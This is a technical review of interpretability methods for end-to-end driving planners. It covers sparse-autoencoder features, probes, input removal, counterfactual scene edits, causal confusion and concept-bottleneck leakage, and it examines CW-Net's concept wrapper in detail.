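$$z_j'=\max(0,\;z_j+\alpha s_j),\qquad \alpha\in\{0,\,0.5,\,1,\,2\}$$

where $s_j$ is roughly the feature's usual variation when active. They did this in the 64 scenes where each feature was already most active. The results therefore show what more of a feature does where it is present, and not whether it could bring on a mode in an unrelated scene.

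Some features worked well as controls. For example, raising feature 137 increased braking by 0.72 standard deviations, and braking increased in all 64 scenes. But this feature belongs to the cluster for fast straight driving, so naming it after its cluster would have suggested the opposite of the effect of raising it.

The same problem appears across the dictionary. For 270 features, Gagvani and colleagues checked whether each feature's correlation with a driving measure had the same sign as the effect of steering that feature. The signs agreed for 59.7% of features on sideways displacement, 56.7% on braking and only 40.3% on curvature. Chance would give about 50%. Correlation is therefore a poor guide to what an individual feature does, even in a planner whose clusters look very tidy.

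For the edits designed to make the car stop, a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking had the same sign in 61% of cases. The correlation between them was $r=0.172$, so the response accounts for only about 3% of the variation in braking effect. The whole planner brakes for a red light, but a single feature's reaction to the light is usually a poor predictor of how hard the car will brake.

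Timing may give a better shortlist of features to test. Jin and colleagues first found key moments in a robot arm's movement, without looking at the network, and then ranked features by whether they switched on or off at those moments. Removing the top features one at a time cut OpenVLA's success rate by an average of 19.2 percentage points, compared with 4.2 points for the features with the highest average activation around the same moments. The advantage disappeared in the part of $\pi_{0.5}$ that produces the movements, where removing almost any highly ranked feature stopped the robot from completing its tasks. In driving, the key moments could be when a car starts to brake or pull out.

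Features can also be used for closed-loop steering, at least in robots. Swann and colleagues found a feature that activates when a gripper is above an object and about to grasp it. When they turned it up, the simulated arm hovered over the object without picking it up, which fits the label well. Neither driving study includes a comparable test in a simulator where the car keeps driving after the change.

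### Correcting the scorer

Gagvani and colleagues also tried using the features to improve SMTS. They froze the planner and trained a small network, the adapter, to predict the error in each path's score from the SAE features, the path and the score. Adding the predicted error to the score sometimes changes which path ranks first. They compared this adapter with one that received the original query instead of the features, and with one whose encoder was the same size but randomly initialised and trained with the rest of the adapter.

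| Adapter's view of the query | Reduction in displacement error | Mean rank of the chosen path |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | – | 16.7 of 50 |
| Original query | 2.74% | 16.2 |
| New encoder | 2.86% | 16.1 |
| SAE features | 3.44% | 15.6 |

These are good controls, and they show that most of the gain doesn't come from the SAE. The original query alone gives 80% of it. On an error of 1.40 metres, the SAE's remaining advantage is about one centimetre. Gagvani and colleagues also used the validation data to decide when to stop training and to measure the result, and they give one figure per adapter with no spread. The SAE computes its features from the query, so it can't add information. At most, it presents the query's information in a form that a small network can use more easily, which doesn't show that a person can read it.

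### Directions with names chosen in advance

Neither driving study cites the other. Motzkus and Bernhard describe theirs as the first structured and general approach to interpreting the decisions of end-to-end driving models. Gagvani and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had applied these techniques to end-to-end driving policies before.

Sparse autoencoders were used in driving research before either study. *Words in Motion* (Taş and Wagner, 2024) applied them to transformers that forecast the movements of road users. These models don't drive a car, so the paper doesn't contradict the narrower claim about driving policies.

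Taş and Wagner started with named classes of movement, such as low and high speed, and sorted recorded movements into them. They took the differences between the network's activations for opposite classes and reduced them to a single direction, called a control vector. Adding a multiple of the speed vector to the activations raises or lowers the forecast speed. In a second version, they took the differences between SAE features instead and decoded the result. This made the change in speed slightly more proportional to the multiple, with a linear fit of $R^2=0.984$ compared with 0.969. A multiple of −50 reduced the forecast speed by roughly 50%.

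When the future speeds in the Waymo recordings were halved, the average error of the model's best forecast was 3.27 metres. Applying the speed vector cut it to 1.17 metres without retraining. Such vectors suit an engineer who already knows which property to look for, whereas an SAE may find a property that nobody thought to name.

A name chosen in advance can still be wrong. Taş and Wagner made separate vectors for speed, acceleration and road-user type (pedestrian or vehicle). The speed vector was only 11.5 degrees from the acceleration vector and 10.9 degrees from the road-user vector, and the SAE reduced these angles to 9.5 and 7.8 degrees. All three vectors mostly mean "faster". Before giving two directions different names, an analyst should check the angle between them and whether steering with each one has a different effect.

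## Tracing a mode to what the car sees and to its situation

Once an analyst can detect a mode, four kinds of evidence can narrow down which cues trigger it. From weakest to strongest, they are maps of the image regions that the network gives weight to, probes that predict scene variables from its activations, tests that remove whole inputs, and edits that change one thing in the scene.

All four work best on the moments just before the mode switches on. A car that has waited for five seconds is stationary and close to whatever is ahead, so its low speed and short gap will correlate with "waiting" even if neither started it.

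### Attention and saliency maps

An early attempt to go beyond the map itself came from Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*. Their network reduces a front-camera image to a grid of 10 by 20 cells and predicts how sharply the car should turn. Before the prediction, it multiplies each cell by an attention weight

$$\alpha_i=\frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j)}$$

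where $e_i$ is a learned score for cell $i$, so the 200 weights add up to 1. Drawn over the image, the weights form a heat map with a few bright patches, typically on lane markings, guardrails and vehicles ahead.

To test the patches, Kim and Canny then sampled 500 points from the heat map and grouped nearby points into blobs. They set all the pixels inside one blob at a time to zero and measured how much worse the steering prediction became. For 62% of the blobs on one dataset and 58% on another, this made no measurable difference, so they discarded those blobs. They explain this by saying that the attention stage has to pass on anything that might matter, such as bushes in places where road signs often stand, and later layers then filter out what doesn't matter.

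The test has gaps that matter for behaviour modes. Kim and Canny excluded frames in which the car was moving at less than 1 metre per second, and their network predicts only steering. Their analysis could therefore class a traffic light as spurious even if it is essential for braking. They also measured the loss of accuracy, so they could miss a region that misleads the network, because masking it would improve the prediction. Someone looking for the cause of a phantom stop should instead measure the change in the output. They also masked only one blob at a time. If either edge of the lane is enough to steer by, masking each edge separately will make both look irrelevant.

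Saliency maps resemble attention maps, but an analyst computes them after training, for example from how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each pixel. A more basic problem is that some popular techniques highlight regions because of patterns in the dataset, regardless of the model's reasoning. *Exploring Latent Pathways* (Bairouk, Maras and colleagues, 2024) cites sanity checks from 2018 that found this. The usual check is to replace the trained weights with random ones and compute the map again. If the new map still highlights the van, the highlighting doesn't depend on anything the policy learned.

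Instead of interpreting a finished network's maps, Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, train a network to have clearer ones. They start from TCP, a driving model for CARLA with one front camera, and add a loss that encourages its feature maps to respond to different places. If $m^l_{ij}$ is the activation of map $l$ at position $(i,j)$ and $\bar f_l$ is the map's average activation, the loss is

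$$\mathcal L_{div}=-\sum_{i,j}\max_l \hat s^{\,l}_{ij},\qquad \hat s^{\,l}_{ij}=\frac{\exp(m^l_{ij})}{\sum_{i',j'}\exp(m^l_{i'j'})}\cdot\frac{\bar f_l}{\max_c \bar f_c}$$

If two equally active maps each put all their weight on one position, the loss is −1 when the positions match and −2 when they differ. Training lowers the loss, so it pushes the maps toward different positions.

The new model drove better on a set of CARLA test routes:

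| Measure | TCP | With the diversity loss |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 53.10 | 61.87 |
| Route completion | 88.39% | 98.35% |
| Red lights run per km | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Collisions with fixed objects per km | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Stop-sign infractions per km | 0.09 | 0.14 |

On CARLA's public leaderboard it scored 70.74, compared with 58.56 for their reproduction of TCP. The exception was stop signs, where TCP did better. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn attribute this to TCP's slow, hesitant driving, because the simulator accepts a stop if the car is going slowly enough inside a marked area. If they are right, TCP often complied with stop signs without using them as a cue.

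The evidence that the maps became more readable is weaker. In four towns, the salient regions covered 27–33% of the pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights in the images, up from 6–9%. But the share of the salient area that fell on these objects stayed at 1% or 2%. So the salient area probably grew about threefold as well, which is odd for a method meant to produce localised features.

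Mirzaie and Rosenhahn also report that total saliency correlates positively with steering in their model (0.122 and 0.186 for its two branches) and negatively in TCP (−0.223 and −0.060). They present this as a large improvement in both branches, but in the first branch the new correlation is weaker than TCP's and accounts for only 1.5% of the variation in steering. The loss may well help the car drive, but we can't use these figures to link any feature map to a decision.

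### Probing for scene variables

A probe tests whether a network's activations contain a particular piece of information. The analyst records the activations $h$ together with a known fact about each scene, such as whether the light is red, and fits a small classifier:

$$P(\text{red light})=\sigma(w^\top h+b)$$

where $w$ and $b$ are learned. The analyst then tests it on streets that were not in the fitting data. As with clustering, an untrained copy of the network is a useful control.

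A successful probe shows that the information is present in a simple form, but not whether the planner uses it. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) reports a clear example of the difference between having information and using it in TransFuser, another CARLA model. TransFuser has an extra output that draws a map of the road from the model's internal features, so it acts as a kind of built-in probe. At one bend, this output drew the road quite accurately while the planned path cut across into the oncoming lane.

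A failed probe is also ambiguous, since the network may store the information in a form that a linear classifier can't recover. Probing is most useful for locating the stage between perception and action where a failure occurred. If the car ran a red light and the probe detects no red light in the activations, the fault probably lies in perception. If the probe does detect one, the analyst should look at the planner next.

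### Removing an input

Removal tests whether the policy needs an input at all. The analyst blanks a camera or overwrites the speed reading, runs the policy again and compares the paths. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, did this with VAD, an end-to-end model that takes images from all round the car together with the car's speed, acceleration and turning. These last readings are known as the ego status. The tests used recorded drives from nuScenes:

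| Input to VAD | Average displacement error | Collisions | Crossings of the road edge | Object-detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% | 45.5 |
| Blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% | 0 |
| Speed halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% | 45.5 |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% | 45.5 |

With blank images, VAD's object detection failed completely, but its paths were on average only 9 centimetres further from the human driver's. When the speed reading was wrong, VAD detected objects as well as before, but its plans were metres off. A probe for nearby vehicles would have succeeded in every test except the one with blank images, but it would not have shown how little the plans depended on those vehicles.

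Without camera images, VAD's collisions rose by almost two-thirds and its crossings of the road edge by half, so it was using the images to some extent. Li, Yu and colleagues conclude that losing the cameras leaves planning largely unaffected, but this is true of the displacement error, not of these two measures. VAD's sensitivity to speed is less of a problem than it seems, because a sensible planner should plan a shorter path if it is given half the car's real speed. VAD's error at half speed is about half its error at zero speed, which is roughly what would happen if it carried on at whatever speed it was given. An engineer should be more worried by how well it did with no images.

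Blanking a camera image removes the van, the stop line and the light together, so a change in the path can't show which of them mattered. A blank image is also unlike anything in the network's training data, so the path may change because the input is unfamiliar. Two ways around this are to substitute an image from another scene, or to train the policy from the start with random inputs missing, so that a missing input is normal. Average results can also mislead, because a policy may not use its cameras on open road but still need them at junctions. An engineer studying a "stopping" mode should therefore run the test on the moments before stops.

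### Editing one thing in the scene

A counterfactual edit is stronger because everything else stays the same. Such edits are easiest with a planner whose input is a list of objects. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) built one for CARLA, *PlanT 2.0*, which receives the true position of each vehicle, pedestrian, obstacle and traffic light, plus a simple drawing of the road, so they could move or delete one object without changing anything else.

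They used this to examine how the planner avoids roadworks, which in CARLA consist of a warning sign with cones behind it. When they moved the roadworks to the opposite lane, the planner still swerved as if its own lane were blocked. It also changed its path when the roadworks were to the right of its lane. When they deleted the cones and left the sign in the lane, it planned a path straight into the sign. The planner therefore reacts to roadworks outside its lane and doesn't avoid every obstacle in it, so "avoiding an obstacle in the lane", the obvious name for this mode, would be wrong.

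Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that the planner reacts specifically to the cones and ignores the sign. Deleting the cones shows that the sign alone doesn't trigger the reaction. To show that the cones alone do, they would also have to delete the sign and keep the cones. The published examples are also single scenes, with no count of how often each reaction occurs. Still, the planner performed well, scoring 92.4 on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes, slightly above the best previous learned planner.

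A policy that drives from camera images is harder to test, because someone has to produce a realistic edited image. Bairouk and colleagues avoid this by editing the network's compressed version of the image. Their model contains a variational autoencoder (VAE), which has an encoder that compresses each image to 32 numbers, called latent variables, and a decoder $D$ that turns them back into an image. A neural circuit policy with 19 neurons computes the steering from the same 32 numbers. For latent variable $j$, their tool makes two new images,

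$$\hat x^{j,+}=D(z+2\sigma_j e_j),\qquad \hat x^{j,-}=D(z-2\sigma_j e_j)$$

where $z$ holds the latent variables of the original image, $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of variable $j$ and $e_j$ picks out that variable alone. The tool subtracts one image from the other, keeps the tenth of pixels with the highest values, and uses a separate image-labelling network to identify what they show. The most common label, such as "road" or "vehicle", becomes the variable's name.

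The tool also feeds the changed variables to the steering network. If the predictions are $\hat y^{+}$ and $\hat y^{-}$, and $\hat y^{0}$ without a change, the impact score is

$$I_j=\frac{\lvert\hat y^{-}-\hat y^{0}\rvert+\lvert\hat y^{+}-\hat y^{0}\rvert+\lvert\hat y^{+}-\hat y^{-}\rvert}{3}$$

This is an intervention, which makes it better than any saliency map. The same change produces both a picture and a steering response, so an analyst can compare them. The names need more caution because the tool always keeps a tenth of the pixels, so it will name a variable even if the two images are almost identical. A variable may also alter the road edge and a distant car together, and be named "road" even though the steering responds only to the car.

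In the tenth of images with the largest steering errors, impact scores ranged from 0.1 to 2.5, compared with 0 to 0.5 in the tenth with the smallest. Bairouk and colleagues suggest that high scores could indicate unusual situations that the model handles badly. Sharp bends might explain the same pattern, since both errors and steering responses are likely to be larger there. The design also seems less accurate than a version with an ordinary convolutional network. Its error on unseen recordings was 4.67, compared with 3.22 for that version, although both figures varied widely between test sets. Bairouk and colleagues compared the model's steering with recorded lane-keeping and did not let it drive.

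Generated counterfactual images reverse the procedure. Instead of choosing an edit and watching the decision, the analyst chooses a different decision and has a program search for a small edit that produces it:

$$z^*=\arg\min_z\;\ell\big(f(G(z)),\,y'\big)+\lambda\lVert z-z_0\rVert^2$$

Here $G$ is an image generator, $z_0$ is its code for the original scene, $f$ is the driving model and $y'$ is the decision the analyst wants, such as "go" instead of "stop". The first term is small when the new image produces that decision, and the second keeps the image close to the original. STEEX and OCTET are methods of this kind for driving models. STEEX keeps the layout of the scene fixed and changes the appearance of regions such as the road or the traffic lights. OCTET represents the scene as separate objects, so it can also move them.

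The search can turn up a cue that nobody had thought of, but the formula doesn't limit the edit to one cue. To change "stop" to "go", the search might make the traffic light slightly greener, the brake lights of the car ahead slightly dimmer and the road slightly brighter. The analyst then knows that these changes together were enough, but not which of them mattered. To find out, the analyst can undo them one at a time and see when the decision reverts. Edits that people request can also change more than they intended. When Gagvani and colleagues used an image editor to add a stop sign, it also deleted parked cars. A physical edit, such as taking a traffic cone off a test track, avoids the image generator.

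### Why the obvious cue is often wrong

A policy trained to imitate people learns whatever predicts their actions, and the best predictor is often not the reason for the action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with an imagined car whose camera images include a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on these images can predict braking almost perfectly from the light, without learning anything about pedestrians. On the road it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking has begun. A second network, trained with the dashboard covered, drives well although it has less information.

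Ordinary testing misses this because the errors fall in very few frames. Suppose a minute of driving contains 600 frames and the driver brakes five times. A policy that repeats the driver's action from the previous frame is wrong only in the ten frames where braking starts or ends. It is right 98.3% of the time, but when it drives, it will never start braking for anyone. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) notes that this is also known as the latching problem, because the policy latches on to its own past actions. The hazard is a hidden common cause of both the braking and the light.

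This can happen even without a camera pointed at the dashboard, because a record of the car's recent movement contains the same information. de Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in the video game GTA V that trained the same network with and without the car's past positions. The network with past positions had a lower error on unseen human driving (0.834 against 0.989). When the two networks drove, however, the one with past positions did worse on every measure. It covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and averaged more collisions (6.5 against 3.4) and more interventions (2.9 against 1.3), though the collision and intervention counts varied widely.

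Their own experiments were on simpler tasks. They added the previous action to the input, for example as a small number in the corner of the screen in the game Pong. The policy again predicted the demonstrations better and played worse. For a remedy, they trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs:

$$\pi_G(X)=f\big([X\odot G,\;G]\big)$$

where $X$ holds the input variables and $G$ is a list of ones and zeros that switches each variable on or off. Training uses random choices of $G$. Afterwards, the method tries different subsets in the task itself and keeps those that earn the most reward. On two control tasks, it found the true causes within tens of attempts. They didn't test the remedy on realistic driving, where trying out subsets on the road would be dangerous and the variables in an image don't come neatly separated.

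VAD's dependence on its speed reading looks related to this problem, although a car's speed is a legitimate input. On the mostly straight roads of nuScenes, a small network without images matched VAD's displacement error, at 0.35 metres against 0.37. When Li, Yu and colleagues trained a simple camera-based planner to recognise the road map as well, its collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78% in turns but rose from 0.40% to 0.91% on straight roads. Turns made up only 13% of the test scenes, so the average collision rate rose. The importance of cues for turning can therefore be almost impossible to see in a score for the whole dataset.

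The third shortcut comes from the route. Many CARLA models receive target points, which are map positions in the centre of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger trained TransFuser once with target points and once with plain commands such as "turn right". With target points, the car completed 84% of its routes and never left them. With commands, it completed 56% and left the route 0.86 times per kilometre.

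To find out why, the researchers forced the car out of its lane and saw that its planned path headed for the nearest target point. The car was mostly steering towards a point on a map, although someone watching it return to its lane would naturally conclude that it was following the lane markings. Steering this way works well if the point is close. If the next point lies beyond a bend, the path cuts the corner, which is how TransFuser planned a path into the oncoming lane even though its own road map was accurate.

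Jaeger and colleagues traced part of the problem to a step that averages the image features over the whole scene, which discards their positions. When they replaced it with a transformer decoder, which keeps the positions, route completion rose to 93% and collisions with fixed objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Training on images from a shifted and rotated camera gave the network examples of recovering from errors and reduced these collisions to 0.10 per kilometre.

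Newer models still have these problems, but the evidence is uneven. The strongest recent example is PlanT 2.0's shortcut involving cones, which is new. Gagvani and colleagues found that their planner's features mostly reflect the car's situation, which fits a continued reliance on the car's own state, though the finding concerns the features and not the driving. The 2023 changes reduced the target-point shortcut in the model that received them. The 2025 model by Mirzaie and Rosenhahn is built on TCP, one of the models in which Jaeger and colleagues had seen that shortcut, and it still takes the destination's coordinates as an input. An engineer should therefore test each new policy directly, by moving the target point two metres to one side or changing the speed reading while the images stay the same.

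### Separating a red light from a stationary car

An invented example shows how to combine these lessons. Suppose a policy has a "stopping" mode that usually comes on when the light is red and a stationary car is waiting at the line. The two usually appear together in the recordings because most red lights have a queue. Saliency maps and probes pick up both the light and the car.

The analyst picks a recording in which the car approaches such a junction at 8 metres per second, and makes four versions of it. The light is either red or green, and the stationary car is either present or removed. Everything else, including past motion and the route command, stays the same. If the policy takes in several frames at once, each edit has to appear in all of them. The version with a red light and the stationary car is the original scene, but it should also go through the image editor so that all four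 versions contain the same traces of editing.

| Red, car ahead | Red, no car | Green, car ahead | Green, no car | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | Stops | Stops | Goes | Either cue is enough, which is how the policy should behave |
| Stops | Stops | Goes | Goes | Only the light matters, so the policy may hit a stationary car when the light is green |
| Stops | Goes | Stops | Goes | Only the car matters, so the policy will run a red light when it is first to arrive |
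| Stops | Goes | Goes | Goes | The policy needs both cues and is unsafe whenever one is missing |
| Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops | Something else is enough, such as the stop line, or the editing itself |
| Goes | Any | Any | Any | The editor has changed the decision, so the test is invalid |

The two middle scenes provide most of the evidence because they are the only ones in which the cues disagree, but the recordings rarely contain them.

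Real results are seldom a clean stop or go, so it is better to record the planned speed after four seconds. Let $v_{rc}$, $v_{r}$, $v_{gc}$ and $v_{g}$ be this speed in the four scenes, in the order of the table. The average effects of removing the car and of turning the light green are

$$E_{car}=\tfrac12\big[(v_r-v_{rc})+(v_g-v_{gc})\big],\qquad E_{light}=\tfrac12\big[(v_{gc}-v_{rc})+(v_g-v_r)\big]$$

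These averages are not enough. A policy that stops for either cue has speeds of 0, 0, 0 and 8, and both effects are 4. A policy that stops only when it has both cues has speeds of 0, 8, 8 and 8, and both effects are again 4. One of these policies is safe and the other runs red lights. What separates them is the interaction,

$$(v_g-v_{gc})-(v_r-v_{rc})$$

which is +8 for the safe policy and −8 for the dangerous one.

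One junction is weak evidence, so the analyst should repeat the test at many junctions and count how often each row of the table occurs. If the policy stops for the car alone at most junctions but for either cue at a few, differences between the two groups of junctions may reveal another cue, such as the size of the traffic light in the image. Editing a shopfront can again serve as the control.

The last check is to rerun the four scenes with the past motion set to zero, as if the car had already stopped. If the policy drives through the green light on a clear road when it starts at 8 metres per second, but stays stopped in the same scene when it starts from a standstill, it is using its own lack of movement as a cue. Its "stopping" mode then needs two entries in the list of cues, one for what starts the stop and one for what keeps the car stopped.

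## Making a planner decide through named concepts

Engineers can use probes and edited scenes to look for cues in a trained planner, but they can also build named concepts into the decision itself. The planner must then determine whether there is a stationary vehicle or a red light ahead before it can choose a path. The layer that holds these values is called a concept bottleneck, and the later stages of the planner receive only its output. Each concept unit has a name before training starts, whereas features from a sparse autoencoder are named afterwards, if at all.

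### Concept bottlenecks

Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020 for classification problems. As *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) defines them, each training example $x$ comes with the right answer $y$ and a list of yes-or-no concept labels $c_1,\dots,c_L$. One network, $f$, predicts the concepts from the input, and a second, $g$, predicts the answer from the concepts:

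$$\hat c=f(x),\qquad \hat y=g(\hat c)$$

On the street with the parked van, $x$ would be the camera image and $y$ would be "stop" or "go". The concepts could be "stationary vehicle in the lane", "stop line" and "red light". If the car stops when these have the values 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, an engineer can set the first to zero, run $g$ again and see whether the output changes to "go". This lets the engineer intervene on a unit with a known name without editing the image.

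Engineers can train the two networks in sequence, fitting $f$ to the concept labels first and then fitting $g$ to the outputs of $f$. They can also train both at once on a weighted sum,

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_Y+\lambda\,\mathcal L_C$$

where $\mathcal L_Y$ is the error in the answer and $\mathcal L_C$ the error in the concepts. For the concept error, *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) adds up a separate penalty for each independent concept and uses a shared one for groups in which only one concept can be true, as with the colours of a traffic light. A small $\lambda$ makes it cheap for $f$ to get a concept wrong whenever that helps $g$.

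The list of concepts also limits what the model can do. If the list has no concept for an ambulance, a car with a strict bottleneck can't give way to one, except by accident. Engineers therefore have a reason to let more information through, and the simplest way is to pass on probabilities instead of yes-or-no values.

### Information that the names don't cover

A bottleneck is hard if it rounds each concept to yes or no before passing it on, and soft if it passes on the probability. Soft values can carry information unrelated to the named concept. Researchers call this leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* credits Margeloiu and colleagues with showing leakage in jointly trained models, and Mahinpei and colleagues with showing it soon afterwards in models trained in sequence.

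In a standard demonstration, a model must classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, such as "is a three" and "is a four". With hard values, the other eight digits all get "no" for both concepts. If all ten digits are equally common, the best possible score is 60%, from getting every three and four right and guessing the rest. Soft values allow a higher score. A seven may get a slightly higher value for "is a three" than an eight does, and the second network can learn to use that difference to recognise sevens.

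*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control* turns this into a quantity, the information that the soft concepts $\hat c$ give about the answer when the hard concepts $c$ are already known:

$$I_{\text{leakage}}=I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c)$$

For example, suppose a car faces a set of scenes with no stopped vehicle, and has to stop for a red light in half of them. The hard concept "approaching stopped vehicle" is "no" in every scene, so it leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether to stop. If the soft unit gives 0.3 at the red lights and 0.1 elsewhere, the planner can use this unit alone to decide correctly every time, so the leakage is one bit. A person looking at the same values would see a low probability of a stopped vehicle in every scene, and could not tell that the unit was making the car stop for lights.

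*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes inter-concept leakage from task leakage. A unit has inter-concept leakage if it carries more information about other concepts than the true labels share, and task leakage if it carries more information about the answer than its own true label does, $I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y)$. The unit in the example has task leakage, and also inter-concept leakage if "red light" is on the list. The paper concludes that accurate concepts don't guarantee a working bottleneck. The example unit leaks even though rounding it at 0.5 gives the right label in every scene.

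*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that leakage also makes interventions misleading. For example, if an engineer sets "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero and the car then runs a red light, the engineer may wrongly conclude that the car stops at red lights because of stopped vehicles, when the unit also carried information about the light. The paper uses information theory to describe an ideal unit as sufficient, meaning it keeps all the information about its concept, and minimal, meaning it keeps no other information. Ordinary concept training mainly rewards sufficiency. Concept embedding models, which use a richer representation of each concept to recover accuracy, tend to leak more.

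Rounding the values is the first thing to try, because it removes the small differences through which soft units leak information. But *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al., 2021) warns that leakage may remain whatever form the concepts take. Errors can cause it: if joint training teaches the "stopped vehicle" unit to switch on at red lights, its rounded value also carries information about the light. Making the units uncorrelated doesn't guarantee that leakage stops either, because one unit can still encode several concepts. The paper also notes that soft values can be useful, because what leaks through them may show an engineer which concept is missing from the list.

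### How CW-Net wraps a planner

MIT and Motional, a robotaxi developer, ran the most thorough test of a concept bottleneck in a real car. The 2024 preprint *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues) presented the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), and *Nature* published a later version on 2 September 2026. The two versions report different studies, so it matters which one a number comes from.

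CW-Net grew out of the Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net), which explained trained agents by comparing the present situation with a few examples that people had chosen, called prototypes. CW-Net also wraps a network that is already trained, but it uses named concepts instead of prototypes because a driver has no time to study an example.

The wrapping takes four steps:

1. The engineers take a trained trajectory-scoring planner and freeze its weights. For every candidate path, this planner computes an internal description of the path in the scene, and its last stage, the reward layer, turns the description into a score.
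2. They remove the reward layer and put a concept classifier in its place. It turns each description into values for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist".
3. They add a new reward layer, which receives only the concept values and produces a score.
4. The car drives the path with the highest score, and a display shows the concepts as it does so.

In the notation for trajectory scoring, the choice becomes

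$$\tau^*=\arg\max_{\tau\in\mathcal T}\; r\big(c(h(o_t,\tau))\big)$$

where $h$ is the frozen part of the planner, $c$ the concept classifier and $r$ the new reward layer. The original planner had $r_0(h(o_t,\tau))$ instead, with $r_0$ its own reward layer.

Training aims to make the concept values match labels for the recorded scenes and to make the new scores lead to the same choices as the original planner's. Kenny and colleagues could instead have trained the new reward layer to imitate human drivers. That might have produced a better driver, but engineers could have learned less from it about the planner they already had. A wrapper that imitates the planner should also copy its mistakes, which someone looking for failure modes needs to see.

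Labelling the concepts takes the most work. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the classifier in the *Nature* version learned from 130 million examples of driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts. A smaller team could generate labels with image-recognition models and then change a concept's definition without making new recordings. However, the labels would inherit those models' errors.

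Kenny and colleagues also describe a parallel variant, which keeps the original reward layer and runs the concept classifier beside it. The classifier is then a probe that reads the planner's internal description but has no influence on the path. The display looks the same to the driver in both variants.

### Good driving from inaccurate concepts

On nuPlan, the driving scores in the preprint were mostly within 1% of the original planner's, with two results slightly outside that range. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Motional's account of the *Nature* version, puts the difference at less than 1%. So replacing the reward layer with named concepts left average scores almost unchanged. The two planners could still make different decisions in individual scenes. For example, the averages could agree even if the wrapped planner stopped needlessly in ten scenes where the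 original didn't, and drove on in ten others where the original stopped.

The concepts themselves were much less accurate. In the preprint, their mean accuracy was 54%, with a precision of 23%, a recall of 77% and an F1 score of 0.31. Precision is the share of positive readings that are correct, recall is the share of true cases that the classifier finds, and F1 combines the two. A concept with exactly the average accuracy, precision and recall would be present in about 16% of the examples, but the classifier would report it in about 55%. A classifier that always answered "absent" would be right 84% of the time but would never detect the concept, so accuracy is a poor measure here. The actual classifier would score lower mainly because of false alarms.

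MIT News says the large dataset lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings, but neither it nor Tomov gives a figure. The Rundown's newsletter article *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* says the supplementary results of the *Nature* version still show errors in classifying concepts. The 54% accuracy figure therefore applies only to the preprint and can't be quoted for the published system.

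It is puzzling that a planner can drive so well using concepts that are so often wrong. The preprint also reports accuracies of 0.94 to 0.95 for ranking paths. These can't be compared directly with the 54% for recognising concepts, because the tasks are different, but they make the planner's performance harder to explain.

Low precision can have a harmless explanation. If the "stopped vehicle" unit gives 0.9 when there is a stopped vehicle and 0.6 when the road is clear, a threshold of 0.5 counts both as positive and the precision is very low. The reward layer can still use the difference between 0.6 and 0.9. In that case the unit tracks the concept it is named after, and the engineers only need to move the threshold or rescale the value before they show it to a driver.

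Leakage would produce the same pattern. The second training target trains the reward layer to reproduce the original planner's choices using any useful differences in the concept values. If the classifier also trains on that target, it learns to produce values that help reproduce those choices, whether or not they match the concepts' names.

The way the labels work could make this worse. A reward layer that sees only concept values can't rank two paths unless their values differ. This is fine if each label describes a path, such as whether it passes close to a cyclist, but MIT News describes labels that belong to scenes. If a label is the same for every candidate path in a scene, a perfect classifier would give every path the same values, and the planner could choose between them only through the classifier's departures from the labels. Engineers should therefore define each concept for a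 scene and a path together.

Two experiments would distinguish the harmless explanation from leakage. In the first, the engineer rounds every concept to yes or no, using the best threshold for each, and lets the planner drive again. A large drop in the driving score would mean that the planner depends on finer detail than the yes-or-no values, though some of that detail may be legitimate, such as how close the cyclist is. In the second, a control, the engineer shuffles the concept labels between scenes and trains another wrapper of the same size. If this wrapper drives as well as the real one, good driving is no evidence that the planner decides through the named concepts.

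### Parked cars, a traffic cone and a cyclist

Motional put CW-Net in one of its test vehicles and drove it on a private track, with a safety driver behind the wheel. Tomov says the planner was an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps". This suits a test of explanations, which needs a planner that makes mistakes, but it means the faults below aren't evidence about Motional's current cars.

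In one test by Kenny and colleagues, the car stopped beside parked cars. This test used the parallel variant, so the concepts on the display did not help choose the path. The explanation therefore needs the same further testing as any other probe result.

In the second test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no such vehicle. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place, so the cone wasn't necessary for the stop.

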